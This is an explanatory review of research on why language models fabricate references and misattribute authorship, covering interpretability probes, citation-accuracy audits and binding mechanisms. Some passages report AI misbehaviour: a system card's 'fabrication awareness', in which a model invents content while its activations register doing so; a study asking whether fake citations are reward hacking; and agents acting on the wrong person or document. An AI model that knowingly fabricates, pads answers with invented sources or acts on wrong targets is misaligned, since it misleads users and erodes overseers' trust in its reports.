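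When researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it declined to answer. The researchers found that the ordinary format of a chat with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. Haiku answers the question about Jordan because his name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Batkin's name does not activate them, so the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku said that he plays chess.

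The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who is one of the study's authors.

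This suggests that moderately famous people could be especially risky to ask about. A model will usually decline to answer if it doesn't recognise the name, and it will usually be right about someone whose work appears often in its training data. With a moderately famous person, it may recognise the name but be unable to recall the work.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. They identified features that distinguish films, cities, songs and basketball players the model can recall facts about from ones it can't. Activating the "unknown" features made the chat version refuse questions about familiar entities, and activating the "known" features made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found these features with tools trained on the base model, so post-training probably linked refusals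 to an existing signal instead of creating a new one.

The general finding rests on more than one model. Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both contain signals of familiarity that affect whether they answer, and the probes of Qwen3 and Mistral described in the previous section found a related signal for papers. The more specific account, in which refusal is the default and a familiar name suppresses it, comes from research on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and larger models may well work differently.

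Some newer evidence suggests that models can internally represent that they are making something up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Anthropic applied it to conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. One pattern it found was "fabrication awareness", in which the model makes something up while its activations indicate that it is doing so. Because the conversations were selected for bad behaviour, they can't show how common this is. The translations may also be wrong.

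### When the right answer loses to a wrong one

Once a model has started to answer, another mechanism determines which name it writes. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) took simple factual questions that models got wrong, such as where a person was born, and checked whether the models contained any trace of the right answer. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated the tests on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion.

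A model processes its input in a series of layers. The last layer gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring token is the model's first choice. Ruscio and Thompson decoded the middle layers to see how strongly each pointed to the first token of the right answer. They called the answer "readable" if this token outscored up to eight decoys, taken from the right answers to other questions of the same type. If a model had no information, the right token would still win about one time in nine by luck. The researchers therefore used three different decoding methods and compared a trained decoder with one trained on random labels. For a substantial fraction of the questions the model got wrong, the right answer was readable by all three methods.

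In these cases the right token loses at the last step. The result depends on a margin,

$$M=z_{\text{right}}-z_{\text{rival}},$$

where z is a token's final score and the rival is the highest-scoring alternative. Part of each score comes from the particular question, and part is a baseline that tends to favour common tokens. A common surname can therefore start ahead of a rare one, and the evidence for the rare name has to make up the difference.

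To test this account, Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right token to the level typical of questions the model answered correctly. In most of the models, this put the right token first in more than half of the failures. Removing the part of the signal associated with word frequency rarely had this effect, so a bias towards common words is not enough to explain the errors.

The edit can't be used to correct these errors in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer beforehand. Even when it worked, most of the full answers were still wrong. A model pushed to start an author's name correctly may still complete it as someone else's name. A decodable first token is therefore weak evidence that the whole name was available.

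Comparing different wordings of the same question gives more convincing evidence. The researchers found questions that a model answered correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, then copied some of its activations from the successful run into the failing one. This transferred support for the right answer. They used activations from unrelated facts as a control. Here the model itself had produced the correct answer, so the information must have been available to it. The result agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that larger models store many facts they fail to recall.

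A coding error in an earlier version of the paper distorted several numbers and one conclusion. The code applied a normalisation step twice, so the reconstructed scores matched the model's actual first choice only 16–88% of the time. After the correction, they matched 96–100% of the time. The findings come from small models and from prompts that called for an answer, so they are weak evidence of when a model would decline to answer.

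### Asking several times who wrote it

Users can ask a commercial chatbot the same question repeatedly, even though they can't inspect its activations. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used repeated questions to detect fabricated references. They asked GPT-4 and several other models for references on computer science topics. They then asked the same model several times who wrote each one, using separate conversations so that it couldn't copy its earlier answers. They treated inconsistent author lists as a sign that the reference might be fabricated, and checked by searching the web for the titles.

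GPT-4 often gave inconsistent authors for references it had invented and correct authors for real ones. The researchers also asked the models directly whether each reference existed, and combining the two kinds of question detected invented references better than either alone. Kalai et al. and Ruscio and Thompson both note that other researchers have since used consistency across related questions to detect many other kinds of hallucination.

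The test works when a model's guesses are spread over many names. If it gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two independent answers agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

If a model picks at random from ten equally likely answers, two of its answers to the same question will agree 10% of the time. If it has memorised one answer and gives it 90% of the time, two answers will agree at least 81% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, a clear warning that it may have been guessing.

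The formula does not distinguish a memorised truth from an error that the model repeats. If Haiku credited Karpathy with the ImageNet paper nine times out of ten, the answer would look reliable. The test can also cast doubt on real papers. GPT-4o could name almost no authors for rarely cited papers, so its answers about a real but obscure paper may be as inconsistent as its answers about an imaginary one. Inconsistent answers are therefore a good reason to check a reference, but they are weak evidence that it is fake. Agreement among several answers should reassure a user much less than finding the paper in a library catalogue.

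### Abstention in the models of 2026

Newer models recall more facts, but they aren't necessarily better at declining to answer when they don't know. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis. But it ranked 15th on a separate measure of how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly. When it didn't know an answer, it was more likely to guess than many models that recalled fewer facts.

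AA-Omniscience tests models on 41 topics, and they answer from memory. Its net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and a declined question counts as zero. This matches Kalai and colleagues' penalty at t = 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on the public questions in September 2026. That was above every other Claude model except Claude Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers.

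The net score alone leaves the rate of wrong answers wide open. If a model declines a share a of the questions and has a net score of 0.57, the share it gets wrong is

$$\frac{0.43-a}{2}.$$

A model that never declines to answer would reach this score if it got 21.5% of the questions wrong, and one that declines 13% of the time would reach it with 15% wrong. A model that declines 43% of the time would have to get all the remaining questions right. This third model is much safer than the first for someone who asks a chatbot for an author and can't check the answer, even though they have the same score.

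The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%. Comparing this rate with Anthropic's figures would not show that Astra makes fewer false attributions, because a hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions, on whether the model can search, and on whether declined questions count in the total.

Tests with short factual answers also miss cases where a model mistakes an old idea for a new one, a less obvious failure to recognise ignorance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in exercises on biological risk. Anthropic judged the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews, but found that it sometimes cited work of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A model that treats an old idea as new has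 no reason to say "I don't know who thought of this first", so the person who did will go without credit.

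## References written from memory, checked field by field

A full reference states several facts, and a model can get some of them right and others wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked each part separately. They asked nine open models, without search, for references on 50 computer science topics. Each prompt specified one of eight citation styles and asked for 5, 10 or 15 references, which makes 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in total. The models had to give five fields for each reference: authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI.

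The researchers' software looked up each DOI in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. If a reference had no DOI, the software searched for the title and picked the closest match among ten candidates, based on title, first author and year. GPT-5.4-mini, with web search, then re-examined every reference that had fully or partly failed this check. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

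The table shows how often each field was right when the prompt asked for 15 references.

| Field | Lowest of nine models | Highest of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Title | 10.9% | 40.2% |
| Venue | 12.5% | 38.6% |
| Year | 21.5% | 40.6% |
| DOI | 6.4% | 53.5% |
| Whole reference | 0.4% | 8.0% |

Authors were the least accurate field for every model, however many references it was asked for. Longer lists were also less accurate. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 57.1% of titles right when asked for five references and 32.5% when asked for 15. The first two references in a list were the most reliable, and accuracy dropped sharply at the third. Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy.

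Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, so at least 13% of its references combined a DOI marked correct with a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model has memorised unusually many identifiers. The lookup procedure may also explain part of the gap. If the software finds a paper through the reference's DOI and then compares the reference with that paper's record, any DOI that leads to a real paper will match, even if it is the wrong paper.

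Three of the models had extra training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Chen and colleagues conclude that such training harms recall of references. The 14-billion-parameter version got 0.4% of references entirely right, against 2.9% for the ordinary Qwen model of that size. The evidence is mixed for the author field, where the 32-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the ordinary model of its size.

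### How strictly to score a list of names

A year is a single number, but an author field can contain ten names, and one mistake may be enough to make the whole field count as wrong. Chen and colleagues don't state their rule for a correct author field. If every name had to be right, the length of the author lists could explain much of the gap in accuracy between authors and titles.

A rough calculation shows how much. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 13.1% of author fields and 40.2% of titles right, a ratio of about one to three. Suppose that it only ever gets the authors right when the title is right, that each paper has five authors, and that each name is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

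$$p^5=\frac{13.1}{40.2}\approx 0.33,\qquad p\approx 0.80.$$

A model that got four names in five right would score this badly if one wrong name made the whole author list count as wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that models get later names wrong more often than the first.

Rao and Callison-Burch scored the same bibliographic entries both ways. When only the first author's surname had to match, 90.7% of author fields were right, which made authors one of the two most accurate fields. When all the surnames had to match, the figure fell to 79.6%, slightly below the figure for titles. A third of the entries that failed only the stricter test had incomplete author lists, and another 27% differed in things like accents or the form of a double surname. The remaining 40% contained extra authors or largely different names. The models could search the web and the prompt gave them the first author,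 so the lenient score overstates how well they identify authors.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, which tested models without search. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. The names in an answer had to match the beginning of the true author list, in order, by surname and first initial, and "et al." could stand for the rest. For a paper by Varga, Lind and Sato, "Varga et al." would pass and "Varga, Holm et al." would fail.

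The models produced 7,581 references to real papers with a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Most of the wrong lists had the right first author followed by invented coauthors. Checking only the first author would have removed most of the accuracy gap between the author list and the other two fields, but would have accepted thousands of false names.

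Strict scoring probably explains much of the gap in Chen and colleagues' data as well. Rescoring their references on the first author alone would show how much. Their accuracy figures are far lower than Topaz and colleagues' partly because Chen and colleagues count every reference, including those to papers that don't exist.

Finding a real paper and naming its authors are also partly separate abilities. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. Opus got the author list right in 78.7% of these references and Sonnet in 28.7%. Some of the difference could come from how many names each model wrote, because the scoring rule favours a model that stops after the first author. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 got 68.4% of author lists right.

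### Probes for each field

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors in a model's activations. They chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of their nine models, and fed its finished references back into it with tags around each field. They recorded the activations at the tokens inside each field and trained a separate probe for each of the five fields to distinguish correct entries from incorrect ones. No topic appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed just by learning which topics the model knew well.

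They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong field a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field but only 0.46–0.59 on the others. For example, the author probe could usually tell wrong names from right ones but could barely tell wrong years from right ones.

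Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes errors in different fields separately, but the probes may have learned something simpler. For example, a probe that has learned to associate certain common surnames with errors can't use them to detect a wrong year, because year fields contain only digits. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done little more than process the digits, so it may just have learned that references with certain years are wrong more often.

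In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser trained a classifier to separate references that his software could verify from the rest. It used 27 simple features of each reference's text, such as the year, the number of authors and the length of the title, and reached an AUC of 0.876 without access to activations or databases. The unverified references had fewer authors on average and rarely included "et al." A text-only classifier for each field would show how much Chen and colleagues' probes gain from the activations.

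The probes read a field after the model has written it, so they can't show whether the model detected an error before writing it. When the researchers repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the sharp separation seems to be specific to one model.

### Neurons that go with errors

The next step was to find individual neurons associated with errors. Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has 27,648 of them, and each adds something to the layer's output. Chen and colleagues measured the size of a neuron's contribution as

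$$c_n=\frac{|a_n|\,\lVert w_n\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where aₙ is the neuron's activation, wₙ is the fixed set of weights through which it affects the output, y is the layer's combined output from all these neurons, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. They averaged this over the tokens of a field, which gave about 1.77 million numbers per field of each reference.

They picked out the useful neurons by training a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They repeated this on 20 random half-samples of the data, kept the neurons that the classifier selected in more than 60% of the runs, and then discarded any whose activity did not rise with errors. This left 78 neurons for authors, 224 for titles, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels as a check, no neuron passed.

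They then changed the activity of these neurons while the model wrote new references. The table shows each field's accuracy when they multiplied the activity of that field's neurons by four or set it to zero. The last column shows the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Field | No change | Amplified fourfold | Switched off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
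| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy in every field. Switching them off raised accuracy by about six points each for titles and authors, left it almost unchanged for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Switching off random neurons did more harm in every field except venue, where the harm was equal.

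These improvements are too small to rely on. Each condition used ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, or about 100 references, so the gain for authors is about six references and could easily be chance. The gain also isn't specific to the author neurons. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, and amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold raised it to 23.7%, the same as switching off the author neurons.

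Accuracy fell further when the researchers amplified the neurons, especially the title neurons, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. The output still followed the required format 99% of the time, so the model had not broken down completely, but such a broad loss of accuracy looks more like general disruption than a mechanism for inventing titles.

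### Ten commercial models

Naser tested ten commercially available models from six developers on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, again without search. His software could not verify between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their references. It gave each reference a score out of 100,

$$S=60\,T+20\,A+20\,Y,$$

where T, A and Y run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the title, authors and year match a database record. A reference needed 80 points to count as real.

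The result depends mostly on the title. A reference with the exact title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes. If the model gives only six words of a ten-word title but gets every author and the year right, T is 0.6 and the reference fails with 76 points. The audit therefore measures misattribution poorly and counts many real papers as hallucinated.

With a threshold of 65 points, the unverified share falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and Kimi K2.5 replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 as the worst model. Across all references, the share drops from 41.7% to 17.4%. The looser threshold probably gives a better estimate of how many cited papers can't be found, because GPT-4.1-mini, which could search the web, judged 71 of 75 sampled references with scores between 65 and 79 to be real.

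Another problem probably makes the headline range too low for references written from memory alone. Naser reports that 74.1% of references failed when the prompt asked for recent advances and 55.0% when it asked for the most influential papers. Both figures are above the overall rate of 41.7%, so that rate must include references from other prompts. Naser also gave the models lists of candidate papers and told them to choose only from those. It seems likely that the overall rate includes these easier prompts, which would lower it.

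Newer models were not always better. The rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the looser threshold, the rates moved in the same directions but by less.

Naser's agreement test is more useful in practice. Of the titles that only one of the ten models produced, 16.5% matched a real paper. The share rose to 87.4% for titles that two models produced and 95.6% for those that three or more produced. Asking one model three times worked almost as well. Of the references that appeared once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Invented answers vary more than memorised ones, as with the repeated questions in the previous section.

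The contrast is partly a result of the method. Two models are most likely to agree on a title word for word if both have it exactly right, and an exact title also earns 60 of the 80 points a reference needs. Agreement between related models is also weaker evidence, because GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave many of the same titles, while most other pairs overlapped much less. A researcher who kept only the shared references would mostly keep famous papers and lose real but obscure ones. Agreement on a title also wouldn't show that any of the models had the authors right.

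### What the prompt demands

As a control, Naser instructed the models not to cite anything, and none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concludes from this that hallucinated references result from requests to cite, but the control mainly shows that the models follow instructions.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, including base models and versions with different amounts of post-training. Asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Answer length does not explain this, because asking for citations led to more fabrication than asking for a longer answer, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one he had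 planned in advance.

Naboulsi asked whether post-training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, and his answer is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where fabrication was most tempting, but it did not. The models may have learned to do what users ask, even when they have no real reference to give.

Stricter citation requirements may make this worse. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims, so dropping the requirements did not make the documents reliable. The sample is small for a comparison across four systems.

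A larger experiment suggests that the kind of requirement matters. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references on 144 questions, without search. With no restrictions, their software matched 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's to real papers. When they required publication dates within a certain period, typically five years ending in 2025, those shares fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. Both models almost always kept to the dates, so a user who checked only the dates would have noticed nothing wrong.

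When the prompt asked for a survey of the literature, with eight references sorted into categories instead of five in a paragraph, Claude Sonnet's share of matched references rose to 47.5%, while that of the much smaller Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. A survey lets a model cite the older, famous papers it reproduces most accurately, many of which a date restriction rules out, but this helps only if the model can reproduce enough of them.

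### A composite reference in a reading list

Composite references also turn up in papers about language models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, preprint, October 2026) cites a quotation benchmark by Berman and three coauthors. The benchmark is real, and *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes it. But Lee's reference list gives the year, venue and page numbers of a different paper, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025).

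| Field | Lee's entry | Berman and colleagues | Abolghasemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Attribution bias in large language models | Same | Different |
| Authors | Berman, Chang, Neill, Black | Same | Five other people |
| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Venue | Findings of ACL 2025, Vienna | Preprint | Findings of ACL 2025, Vienna |
| Pages | 21105–21124 | None | 21105–21124 |

A title search finds the right paper, and the authors match in full and in the right order. A check limited to those two fields would therefore pass the entry. So would Naser's scoring rule, since the title and authors alone earn 80 points. Zhao, Tang and Qian use different weights (0.60 for the title, 0.20 for authors, 0.15 for the year and 0.05 for the venue) and a threshold of 0.85. They give half credit for a year that is off by one, so the entry scores at least

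$$0.60+0.20+0.5\times0.15=0.875$$

and counts as an existing reference even if the venue earns nothing.

Checking the year separately would reveal a mismatch, but a tolerant checker might attribute it to the usual delay between a preprint and its publication, and excuse the venue for the same reason. That delay can't explain the mismatch here, because the conference took place in July 2025 and Berman and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released that November.

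Lee's entry credits the right people with the benchmark, but its page numbers, 21105–21124, lead to Abolghasemi and colleagues' paper in the proceedings. Berman and colleagues cite that paper with the correct authors, pages and DOI. The entry does not show how the two records were mixed. It has no DOI, so a program that checks only identifiers would have nothing to look up.

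## Keeping each name with its own claim

A model can credit the wrong person even when the right name is in its input. Suppose a prompt reads, "Varga found that street lighting cuts moth visits to clover. Holm found that road salt stunts hawthorn. Sato found that gaps in hedges delay dormice." The user then asks who found that road salt stunts hawthorn, and the model answers "Sato". Both the name and the finding come from the prompt, but the model has matched them incorrectly. This is an error of binding, which means keeping track of which finding belongs to which researcher.

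To answer the question, the model has to represent which name goes with which finding, not just which names and findings occur in the prompt. If the pairs first appear in the prompt, the model can't have learned them in training, so it has to hold them in its activations while it reads.

### A shared label for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks the two members of a pair with matching internal labels. Their main prompts stated, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. On this account, the model gives Alice and France one label and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country whose label matches his.

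They suggested that the model simply adds the label to its representation of the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

Here e is a person, a is a country and k is the pair's number. The f terms represent who or what the word refers to, and the b terms are the labels.

If this is right, researchers should be able to swap the labels without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations for countries mentioned second, over many prompts, and subtracted the average for countries mentioned first. Averaging removes the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two labels. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, then did the same for the people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, still gave the answer that the prompt supported.

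| Question about | No change | Countries' labels swapped | People's labels swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

The most convincing result is in the last column, where swapping both sets of labels makes the pairs match again and accuracy recovers. The edits therefore can't just have damaged the activations. Random vectors had almost no effect.

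Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they examined, but they also found a question-answering task in which a model used a different mechanism.

Part of the label encodes order of mention. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the model's middle layers along which the activations for the boxes line up in the order of the list. When they moved the activations for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contains the stone, and after two steps it answered that Box Z contains the map. The steps were not perfectly regular, with some items coming up twice and others being skipped.

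A label can encode that a person was the second one mentioned without encoding that the name was the fourteenth word. Labels that encode order therefore need not conflict with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results. When they changed the position in the text that the model registers for each name, its answers hardly changed.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) changed the label at the question instead. They trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the final "Bob" is the question and the correct continuation is "tall". At that final word, they subtracted the average activation for questions about the first entity and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. The models then gave the other entity's attribute in up to 100% of trials. Li and Webb estimated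 the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so the labels did not depend on particular names.

The effect was weaker with less varied training data. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the edit changed 23% of answers. These models handled only two pairs at a time and are far smaller than any commercial chatbot, so the experiment is better evidence of how labels can arise than of how chatbots use them.

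### Longer lists

A literature summary may cover twenty papers, and in a list that long, order of mention becomes a poor guide to which claim belongs to which name. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 20 groups. They copied activations from one prompt into another so that different mechanisms pointed to different answers, then checked which answer the model gave.

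At the beginning and end of a list, the models mostly followed order. In the middle, the order signal spread over neighbouring items and determined only about 20% of the answers. Two sharper mechanisms then mattered more. The researchers describe the score of item i as

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the item that the order signal points to, and wider for items in the middle. The other two terms each support exactly one item. The lexical mechanism finds an item through the word in the question, and the reflexive mechanism points directly to the answer. For Gemma-2-2B, this formula matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only order, without the bell curve's spread, scored 0.44, worse than treating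 all the items as equally likely.

The two sharp mechanisms suit different questions. The lexical mechanism works well for "What did Varga find?", because the model has already read "Varga" when it reaches her finding and can store the name there. For "Who found that street lighting cuts moth visits?", the answer is Varga's name, which comes before the finding. A model of this kind can only look back at earlier text, so it can't store the finding with the name and has to use the finding to retrieve a pointer to the name.

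In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms point to the same item, so an imprecise order signal need not cause an error. An error is more likely when the other two mechanisms also weaken. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 500 tokens of filler (roughly the length of two abstracts) between neighbouring groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the order signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

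### When the right pairing is still readable

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often models get such pairings wrong. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about which action belonged to one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs for every trial, so knowledge from training couldn't help. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

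Error rates ranged from 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B to 89.1% for Pythia-410M. Size was only one factor, since the ordinary version of OLMo-2-7B had an error rate of 31.3%, compared with 5.7% for the version trained to follow instructions. Today's leading chatbots are much larger than any of these models and would probably make few mistakes on a list of eight.

The researchers then trained a probe to read the right action from the model's activations at the end of the question. On trials the model got wrong, the probe was right 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed actions at random. They call the trials where only the probe was right "legible failures", because the activations still contain the right pairing. They also kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer tended to change with the question, so it wasn't just picking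 up which words were in the list or which came last.

Results vary widely among the 16 models in the average. The table shows six of them. The repair test used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, so its accuracies aren't comparable with the error rates.

| Model | Wrong answers | Probe right when model wrong | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | Too few errors | 89.0% | 89.7% |
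| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 5.7% | Too few errors | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.3% | 51.9% | 48.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9% | 27.6% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.7% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 28.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 74.1% | 63.9% | 32.3% | 75.2% |

Ravulapalli and colleagues tried to correct the model's errors by pushing its activations away from its own answer and towards the probe's whenever the two disagreed. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, unlike the edit by Ruscio and Thompson described earlier. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 16.8 points on average. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

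The repair also turned between 3% and 36% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right. In DeepSeek-Coder, even pushing the model towards the known right answer corrected only 18% of errors, so a better probe would not have helped much. A simpler repair restated, just before the question, the pair that the probe had read. This raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average across six models, but lowered it by 5.3 points in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already right 94% of the time.

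Both methods need access to the model's activations. The probe also did little better than chance on errors where a later instruction in the prompt had replaced an earlier pairing. This is worrying for research summaries, where a later paper may correct who did what. The researchers make no claims about natural text, and answering questions about random pairs with single words is very different from writing a paragraph on moth ecology.

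### The right tool and the wrong Alex

Binding errors can do more damage when a model acts on its answer. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models as agents, which can use software such as email and calendars. The 60 office tasks included emailing "Alex" about a launch and deleting an old launch plan. The agents always chose the right tool, but under the four methods designed to act directly, they used it on the wrong person, document or event in 24–26% of runs.

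These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. The four methods required the agent to act, but some tasks had no right answer because several documents fitted the description equally well. Any action on such a task counted as an error. The reported rates imply that about five of the 60 tasks were of this kind and another eight depended on dates or times. Together, these 13 tasks account for 65 of the 78 errors under the most direct method. The error rate was 20% when two people or objects had similar names and zero when there were several versions of a document.

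Two other methods let the agent ask or hold off when it was unsure. They eliminated the errors but completed only 26–32% of the tasks, whereas the direct method got 74% right. The agents must have held off on many tasks they could have done correctly.

Working out which person a name refers to is a different problem from the one in the label experiments, though researchers call both "binding." Feng and Steinhardt's prompts stated who lived where. An agent may match every record in an address book to the right person and still be unable to determine which Alex the user means. The same problem arises in attribution when a prompt mentions two researchers called Wang and the user asks what Wang found.

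### "What did she write?" and "Who wrote this?"

A model that answers without looking anything up relies on links it learned in training, and these can work in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name.

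Facts with the name first produced the same pattern. The model correctly answered 50.0% of questions in the trained order and none in reverse. Given only the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Neither rewording the facts nor adding other facts in both orders helped.

The researchers saw a similar asymmetry in GPT-4 with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name from one of these pairs, it could name the celebrity 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training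 text.

None of this applies to facts in the prompt. If the prompt states that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", a model can easily answer both who composed it and what Hawthorne composed. So with a paper's first page in the prompt, a model should be able to say who wrote the paper about as easily as what its authors wrote.

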